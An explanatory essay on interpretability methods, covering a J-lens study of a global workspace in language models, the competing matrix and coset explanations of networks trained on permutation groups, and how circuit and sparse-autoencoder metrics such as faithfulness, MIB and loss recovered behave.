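Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of them can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have something with similar functions, a small set of representations that the model can report, hold in mind on instruction and reason with, while most of the processing happens elsewhere. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

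They look for these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the model's state is a list of numbers $h_{\ell,t}$. A slight change in that state also changes the final state $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same position and later ones. The J-lens averages this effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

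The average runs over positions $t$, positions $t' \geq t$ and 1,000 ordinary prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn the final state into token scores gives one direction in layer $\ell$ for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "orange" is the one that, on average, most directly raises the score for "orange" now or later. Averaging is meant to pick out what the model is disposed to say in general rather than in one context. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the states that consist of a few such directions, usually no more than 25.

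In one of the study's opening examples, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". In another example, they told the model to focus on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top reading at several layers was "orange".

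They then turned these examples into measurements. For the naming task, they used 14 categories and counted how often a swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers. To test whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept, they recorded the model's state before it answered a request to talk about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

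| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The part inside the J-space typically contains only 6–7% of the variance in the concept's representation, which makes its effect striking. However, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. That part is naturally nearly four times smaller than the remainder, so the table compares their effects at equal strength, not their usual contributions. In a related experiment that partly addresses this concern, the researchers injected a concept while the model read a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought. Injecting the remainder produced few reports of the concept, even at several times the strength.

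A more serious problem is that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some connection with verbal report is expected, as the researchers acknowledge. The 88% and 5% results show that the connection is strong and specific, but a large difference in this direction was likely from the start.

The same applies to a control in which they held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values while swapping the rest. The remaining 5% effect fell to zero, which they take as evidence that it had worked through the J-space. In the last layers, however, a word's J-lens direction is almost the same as the direction the model uses to compute that word's score. If the control included those layers, it would have blocked nearly any change to the answer, whatever route it took.

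The experiments on other functions are more informative because the construction of the lens doesn't guarantee their results. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about a concept while it copied text, the concept appeared in the J-lens in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. It almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling the model to ignore the concept also made it appear sometimes, though less often. These results could partly come from mentioning the word, since they found that a bare mention can work almost as well as an instruction to focus. But a mention can't explain the arithmetic example. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which was in the prompt.

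They also report that a model with its J-space suppressed can still write fluently and understand its input but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. The experiment could have refuted the broader claim, because if the model had still reasoned well but lost its fluency, the J-space would have looked like ordinary machinery for producing words.

The most unusual test uses training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation should affect its reasoning in another. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same contexts without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Ablating the new J-space representations largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than the improvement alone, which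 almost any training on ethical text could have produced.

These experiments differ in task, prompt and type of outcome, and the team repeated key results on other Claude models. However, nearly all of them depend on the J-lens, so an error in that tool could affect nearly all of them. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token unless the researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The team got broadly similar results with variants of the method and with the logit lens, an older tool that does not correct for differences between layers. But both tools read the model's state as words, so a representation that matters for reasoning but has no close connection to any word could be missing from all these results.

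Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment before publication and released their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of these researchers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the study, so they were not neutral judges of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, during which the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions. They mark the passages about findings that arrived after their first draft. These exchanges were a stronger check than a commentary on a finished paper, because critics could ask for experiments whose results nobody knew yet.

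Much of the disagreement is likely to be about the name "global workspace", which a critic can reject while accepting every measurement. In the theory, the brain's workspace receives input from separate specialised processors and sends information back to them in loops. Gurnee and colleagues concede that a language model has no obviously separate processors, that the broadcasting they observe happens in a single pass, and that they don't know whether anything in the model corresponds to "ignition", the sudden entry of information into the brain's workspace. The dispute would be testable only if the two sides agreed which of these properties a workspace must have.

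*J-Space*, an outside article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the evidence depends less on Anthropic's own systems. The article concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

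## Deciding between rival explanations of the same network

An explanation can pass every test its authors set even if a rival would pass them too. This happened in 2023, when two teams studied the same kind of small network on the same mathematical task and gave contradictory accounts of how it works, both supported by ablations. Disagreements about larger networks should be harder to settle, because this network has only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand its task.

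### The task

The network learns to combine permutations. A permutation of three cards is an instruction for rearranging them, such as "swap the cards in slots 1 and 2". There are six: leave the cards alone, swap one of the three pairs, or rotate all three cards in either direction. Doing one permutation after another always has the same effect as one of the six, and each has a permutation that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a group, and this group is called S₃.

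The two teams worked mainly on S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects. Given two permutations x and y, the network has to name the product xy, which means doing y first and then x. Each hidden neuron $i$ looks up one number for x and one for y, adds them, and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU function). The network then scores every candidate answer z:

$$f(z \mid x,y) = w(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,]$$

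The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, so researchers can check them all.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For S₃, number the corners of an equilateral triangle from 1 to 3. Every rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle (or leaves it alone), and a 2×2 matrix ρ describes each one. On this account, the network

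1. looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y),
2. multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z, for each candidate z, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, a sum called the trace.

If z is the right answer, step 3 undoes xy and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the identity has trace 2, a reflection has trace 0 and a 120-degree rotation has trace −1.

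The evidence looked strong. In a network trained on S₅, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not worsen its performance. The numbers the network looks up for x and y lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the entries of the matrices of those representations. When Chughtai and colleagues ablated the part of the hidden layer corresponding to the product in the larger representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

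One weakness was that, in the neurons for that representation, the product ρ(xy) accounted for only 11% of the variance, while the separate matrices for x and y accounted for 77%. The team also never worked out how the ReLU performs the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They proposed that each neuron detects whether the product has a particular property. With three cards, a neuron might detect whether the card in slot 1 ends up in slot 3. The permutations that do this form a coset. A coset is made by taking a smaller group inside the full group (here, the permutations that leave the card in slot 1 where it is) and following each of its members with the same permutation.

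A single neuron can nearly determine whether applying the permutation y and then x moves the card in slot 1 to slot 3. If y moves the card to slot k, and x fills slot 3 with the card from slot m, the card reaches slot 3 exactly when k = m. Suppose the network assigns the numbers 3, 0 and −3 to the three slots, and the neuron subtracts the number for k from the number for m. Of the nine combinations, the result is zero in the three where k = m, positive in three and negative in three. The ReLU turns the negative results into zero, so the neuron fires in only three of the six cases where the card does not reach slot 3. A second neuron that subtracts in the opposite order detects the other three. With enough such tests, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

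Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For over 99% of the neurons, grouping permutations by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variance of the neuron's values, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅. They then tested interventions that, under their explanation, should either break the networks or leave them working, and every prediction was correct.

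### Why both sets of tests passed

Much of the evidence for matrices was also evidence for cosets. In S₃, a candidate answer can differ from the right one in three ways:

| What separates the candidate from the right answer | Number of candidates | Trace in step 3 | Cards that both put in the same slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A swap of two cards | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A move of all three cards | 2 | −1 | 0 |

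The number of cosets that contain both xy and z is always one more than the trace. A network that multiplied matrices would therefore rank the answers in the same order as one that counted these shared cosets, and comparing the scores with the traces could not tell the two apart. Stander and colleagues argued more generally that the scores track the traces because the network counts the shared cosets.

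Their own interventions had the same weakness. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so the network cannot be using cosets in the proposed way. The results went in the same direction anyway:

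| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lookup tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | 99.88%, with lower loss |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
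| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result especially informative because the matrix account did not predict it. Wu and colleagues found a mundane explanation. The ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value. In their account of the S₅ networks, the terms without absolute values cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so switching from ReLU to the absolute value only doubles the output. This makes the network's predictions more confident, which lowers the loss if its answers are already right.

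### A third explanation, and a proof

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't shown how the neurons combine. The missing piece is easy to see in the triangle. Each matrix moves the three corners around, so the matrices themselves act as permutations of a small set of vectors. In the proposed circuit there is one neuron for each pair of corners $b$ and $b'$, and the total score is

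$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}[\,a^\top (b - b')\,]$$

where $a$ is a fixed direction and $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes x. When z = xy, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The ReLU is then zero for the pairs with $b = b'$, which would otherwise have lowered the score, and the remaining pairs raise it.

For example, suppose the corners have length 1 and lie at 3, 0 and −3 along the direction $a$, as in the coset neuron example above. The right answer scores 6, the three candidates that differ by a swap score 1.5, 1.5 and −3, and the other two both score −3. The corresponding traces are 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1. They explain 80% of the variance in the real scores, so a researcher who tested for traces would probably accept the trace explanation, even though the network never computes a trace.

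The formula also explains both earlier findings. The lookup numbers are mixtures of the entries of ρ, as in the matrix account. They are also constant on cosets, because every permutation that takes a given corner to the same place gets the same number. Any function with both properties must have this form, but a function with only one of them need not.

To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a guarantee about accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and then

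1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other,
3. calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealised ones, and
4. counts the questions on which the margin is larger than this limit.

If the margin is 10 and the scores can stray by at most 6, the real network must answer correctly. If they can stray by 12, it may still answer correctly, but the program can't count that answer as correct. A false explanation can't push the result above the true accuracy. The explanation's symmetry makes the margin the same for every question, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once in step 2.

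They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every question, with no explanation | 100% | 2.20 s |
| The new explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| The new explanation, only the 55 networks without a visible departure from it | 91.7% | not reported separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average was 50.4%, but most of the networks fell into two groups. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the failures were networks that depart from the explanation, for instance because the direction $a$ varies from neuron to neuron, yet these networks had passed the tests for both matrices and cosets. Without the proof, the team might have claimed to understand all 100 networks.

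The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn someone else's informal account into a program, and they concede that some of their pessimistic assumptions may have been unnecessary. A bound of zero can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that the bound is loose. A high bound is much harder to dismiss, although another explanation might have done as well. The new account also covers a smaller share of the networks trained on another group, A₅, 78% of which departed from it.

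Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for community review, and say that the two original studies' methods made them incomparable. This seems to understate the problem with the methods. Both teams studied the same architecture on the same group, but they mostly ran tests that the other team's explanation would also have passed.

### Choosing tests that separate rivals

How much a result favours explanation A over explanation B depends on how strongly each of them predicted it:

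$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under explanation A divided by its probability under explanation B. If both explanations predict the result with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after ten more tests of this kind. If A gives the result a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by nine.

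The absolute-value test shows how easily researchers can underestimate the probability of a result under the rival explanation. The networks that add modulo 53 also improved, and modular addition is one of the tasks that Chughtai and colleagues explained with matrices. The probability of improvement under the rival explanation was therefore probably closer to 0.9, about the same as under the coset explanation, so the test provides almost no evidence for choosing between them. Someone who had put that probability at only 0.1 would have mistakenly multiplied the odds for cosets by nine.

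Political scientists face a similar problem when they try to explain a single event, such as the outbreak of a war. In process tracing, they look for detailed evidence of the steps that led to the event, and they sort tests by what passing and failing would show. The probabilities in this table are only illustrations:

| Type of test | Probability of the result if A is true | If B is true | Odds for A if the result appears | Odds for A if it doesn't |
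|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.5 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | × 1.6 | ÷ 8 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | × 15 | × 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | × 19 | ÷ 19 |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain a candidate, but passing adds little support. The interventions on the S₅ networks were hoop tests. If the network had kept working after one sign was reversed, that would have counted heavily against the coset account. A smoking gun is evidence that is hard to explain in any other way, though its absence means little. The high accuracy bounds come close to being smoking guns, because a wrong account of the weights would be very unlikely to produce them.

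Stander and colleagues also ran a test that separates the two explanations fairly well. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons tied only to related subgroups, which often share a representation. The matrix account groups neurons by representation and does not explain this difference.

For someone planning such a test, a workable order is:

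1. State both explanations in terms of the same network and the same components.
2. Write down what each predicts for every test you could run, and drop the tests on which they agree.
3. Estimate how often the result appears when your explanation is false. If possible, run the test on a network in which it can't be true, as Wu and colleagues did.
4. Ask someone who holds the rival view whether you have stated its predictions fairly.
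5. Keep some probability for "neither".

Step 5 matters because a likelihood ratio compares only the explanations on the list. In the S₅ dispute, nobody's list in 2023 included the best explanation found so far.

### When several explanations fit

Sometimes researchers have no test that rules out all but one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations could, in principle, determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability make explanations identifiable in this sense.

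Researchers trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They used both usual strategies. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that reproduce its behaviour and then for logic gates that match the neurons in each circuit. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should.

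No stage of the analysis produced a unique explanation. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had many valid interpretations. Two different algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, and each matched it in several parts of the network.

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Let the inputs $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let the two hidden neurons be $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. The output $h_1 - 2h_2$ is XOR. The first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and there are six ways to label these as true or false using both labels. If 1 and 2 count as true, the neuron computes OR. If only 2 does, it computes AND. If only 1 does, it has already computed XOR. The second neuron has two possible labellings, so there are twelve readings in all. Eight of them are consistent with the output on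 every input. They amount to two stories, apart from swapping the words "true" and "false":

- The first neuron computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is true when the first is true and the second isn't.
- The first neuron computes XOR, and the output just copies it.

One ablation shows which explanation is better. Setting $h_2$ to zero when both inputs are 1 changes the output from 0 to 2, but under the second explanation it should have stayed false. One more test was enough in this case, but Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations that also scored perfectly on interventions.

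The evidence still rules out some readings, so explanation isn't arbitrary. In the example, four of the twelve readings failed before the ablation, and half of the rest failed after it. Some of the surviving explanations may also be true together. If a network contains two circuits and each is enough to produce the behaviour, both are there, and it is a mistake to call either one *the* circuit. Explanations at different levels of detail needn't conflict either, although Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded that kind of variety by holding the goal and the type of simplification fixed.

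Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the network is enough for someone who wants to do those things, but someone who wants to know how the network works needs stricter criteria, or several criteria that an explanation must meet together. I think the pragmatic standard is sound only within the range of inputs and interventions that somebody has tested. Two explanations that agree within that range can disagree outside it, where people most want to rely on them.

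It is unclear whether the problem is worse or better in large networks. An explanation of an XOR network has to match it on only four possible inputs. A language model allows far more observations, but it also has many more circuits to choose from.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why rival explanations can fit the same network. The first is underspecification, where there is too little data to choose between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same activations. The remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to simple probes. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, so ablating one may change nothing because another compensates. More data of the same kind won't help here, but more targeted interventions may, such as ablating two components together.

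### Interventions that wake a dormant pathway

Even a successful intervention can lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described such an illusion in subspace patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation along a chosen direction.

Suppose a network copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons with the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron carries x but has no effect on the output. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but the output would change if it weren't. The third neuron alone supplies the output's value.

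We can run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. This adds 2 to each of them, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes as it would if the network stored x along this direction, but the third neuron, which actually carries x to the output, hasn't changed. The patch used the first neuron's information about x to activate the dormant second neuron, which changed the output.

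A researcher can expose this by patching the two parts separately. Patching only the first neuron changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching only the second changes nothing because it is zero in both runs. A direction is suspect if it works only when it includes a part that doesn't affect the output. The risk is greatest when an optimiser searches for the direction with the largest effect, since it will use a dormant pathway if that increases the effect.

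Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models. In a published reply, researchers who work on methods of this kind, including Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, argued that the definition of the illusion is too broad because it also covers some explanations that people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

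The two sides can largely agree about what happens when somebody patches the direction and still disagree about what to call it. The direction in the example works for someone who only wants to control the output, but it is the wrong explanation of how the network normally copies x, and I don't see how a better name would change that.

### Simplicity and other virtues

When tests can't decide between rival explanations, people tend to prefer the one that is simpler or connects more facts. Philosophers call these qualities explanatory virtues. The virtues are most useful when researchers can say how they measured them.

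Wu and colleagues measured simplicity as compression. Trying all 14,400 questions gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding of the network, so they judged an explanation by whether it reached a similar guarantee with less computation. They point out that causal interventions have no such measure, since these test whether an explanation is faithful but not how much it simplifies. The measure is incomplete because the running time excludes the search for the explanation, and the team ran the fragile part of that search several times on each network and kept the version with the best bound.

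The later account also explains a result it wasn't designed to explain. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned one representation of S₅ much more often than another, even though both use 4×4 matrices. They had expected networks to learn simple representations more often, and had measured simplicity by the size of the matrices. In the later account, the common representation needs a set of 5 vectors and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of these sets gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them.

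An explanation that looks simple to a mathematician may be hard for a network to implement, and vice versa. The simpler explanation can also be false. In the small XOR network, the simpler of the two explanations is that the first neuron computes XOR and the output copies it, but a single ablation refutes this. A researcher should therefore use simplicity only to choose among explanations that still fit the results of tests designed to distinguish them, and should say so when simplicity alone decided the choice.

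## How interpretability metrics work and how reliable they are

Most of the scores that researchers use to compare interpretability methods apply either to circuits or to sparse autoencoders.

### Scoring a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object.

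"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that GPT-2 small uses a circuit of 26 attention heads to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A few "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

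Their scores all use the logit difference. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before it turns these numbers into probabilities. The logit difference $F$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over many sentences. For the whole model $M$ it is 3.56. To run the proposed circuit $C$ by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names.

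The simplest score is faithfulness, which compares the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The circuit alone had a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do little or something else, had started copying the name. A circuit without these backup heads could be faithful and still give a false prediction about this ablation. They therefore added two criteria:

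- Completeness: for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. In words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after the same ablation.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large. In words, each component should matter at least when certain others are missing.

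Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, A and B, and either one alone or both together produce a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only A gets a perfect faithfulness gap of 0. But ablating A reduces the proposed circuit's score to 0, while the full model still scores 3 because of B, so the incompleteness is 3. If the researcher proposes A and B together, removing one component of A changes nothing, and the component looks useless. However, if B is removed first, removing that component lowers the score from 3 to 0, so it belongs in the circuit.

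The GPT-2 circuit did reasonably well on minimality, although some components changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Its completeness was less convincing. There are too many sets $K$ to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then searched for the largest gap by adding components one at a time, and found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. They could not interpret most of these sets.

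They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, no worse than the full circuit's, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the more detailed explanation. Ablating random sets and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### How the ablation changes the score

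The 87% depends on decisions that many readers would skip over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again and changed one decision at a time:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the faithfulness percentage |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not clearly so when ablating connections |
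| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit says each head matters | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average activation | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject before the indirect object | Higher than for the opposite order |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages | Much higher |

The circuit's description specifies both connections and token positions, so the most natural test is the version that uses both. In that version the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit usually favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

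The difference in the last row of the table depends only on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Both calculations are correct, but a sentence on which the model barely prefers one name over the other can dominate the average of the percentages. On a few real sentences, the percentage reached tens of thousands.

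How closely the circuit matched the model also varied widely between ordinary sentences. It matched on average partly because it overshot on some and undershot on others, and a good explanation of the mechanism should not depend on such errors cancelling out.

Some of these decisions have a right answer. If a circuit consists of connections, for example, researchers should ablate connections. In other cases, Miller and colleagues argue, the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with an average keeps whatever is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Replacing activations with zero also destroys this shared information, so the circuit would have to include whatever makes the model produce a name.

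Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on whether researchers test it by zeroing its activation or by swapping in one from another text. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". Its algorithm is known exactly because its weights come from a compiled program instead of training. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which doesn't depend on the text, so swapping changes nothing, while zeroing breaks the program. An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, but the algorithms all searched by swapping, so they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same method to define the true circuit and to search for it, and made all three algorithms work on connections, each one recovered the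 circuit perfectly.

Faithfulness percentages are hard to compare across papers. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### Comparing circuit-finding methods with MIB

One solution is for everyone to use the same procedure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. It pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual input, which supplies the activations for patching. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains new names and objects.

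They define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the two inputs' answers, $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network gets 0, and one that matches the whole network gets 1.

A method can usually produce a circuit of any size, so MIB scores it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best. Here are two invented methods, scored at only four sizes:

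| Share of connections in the circuit | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Method A scores better on CPR because its medium-sized circuit outperforms the network, perhaps by leaving out components like the negative name movers. Method B scores better on CMD because its circuits behave like the network. CPR is the better metric for finding which parts help with a task, while CMD is better for explaining the network's whole algorithm. Earlier papers often conflated these aims, calling both "faithfulness".

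Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. On this model they could check directly whether a method gives the right connections higher scores. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. Some of the results for the indirect-object task were:

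| Method | How it rates a connection | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Edge activation patching | Patches it and measures the effect | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | Estimates that effect from gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average | Same, but with average activations | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
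| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Refines the estimate in several steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | Compares vectors, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The strongest case for metrics is that researchers can compare any new method directly with existing ones and stop using those that do badly. In one comparison, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across all tasks. Information flow routes did worse than random selection on Llama, and methods that choose whole components did worse than those that choose connections.

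The difference on GPT-2 in the table is poor evidence about which version of attribution patching finds the true circuit. The version with counterfactual activations scores about ten times better than the one with average activations, but MIB also tests circuits with counterfactual activations. As Mueller and colleagues point out, this version therefore has the advantage of being evaluated in the same setting in which it searched. On the model with the known circuit, the version with average activations did slightly better.

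Edge activation patching is even less consistent. It had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may miss their joint effects.

In a separate part of MIB, methods try to locate a particular concept inside a model, such as the answer it has chosen. The test replaces the activations at the proposed location with those from another prompt and checks whether the output changes as a simple algorithm predicts. On easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B's output matched the prediction in 82% of cases when the method selected ordinary neurons and in 70% when it selected SAE latents by the same procedure (both averaged over layers). Directions trained specifically for the concept reached 88%. Across tasks, SAE latents were no better than neurons.

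The success of the trained directions is hard to interpret because they were optimised for this score and may achieve it through dormant pathways like the one in the copying example.

### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who build SAEs usually start by measuring four numbers. The first is L0, the number of latents active on an input, averaged over many inputs. The second is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (2.8, 1.1, 1.6), and two of its eight latents are active. L0 for this input is 2, and the error is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.21. More active latents generally allow a smaller error, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed.

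Loss recovered measures how much the error matters to the language model:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. With made-up losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the score is (3.2 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96. This is nearly perfect, mainly because zeroing a layer increases the loss so much. But a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability.

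An SAE can score well on all three metrics and still explain nothing. *SAEBench* describes an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited latents and could assign a separate one to every possible activation. L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the latents would only be a list of everything the model had represented.

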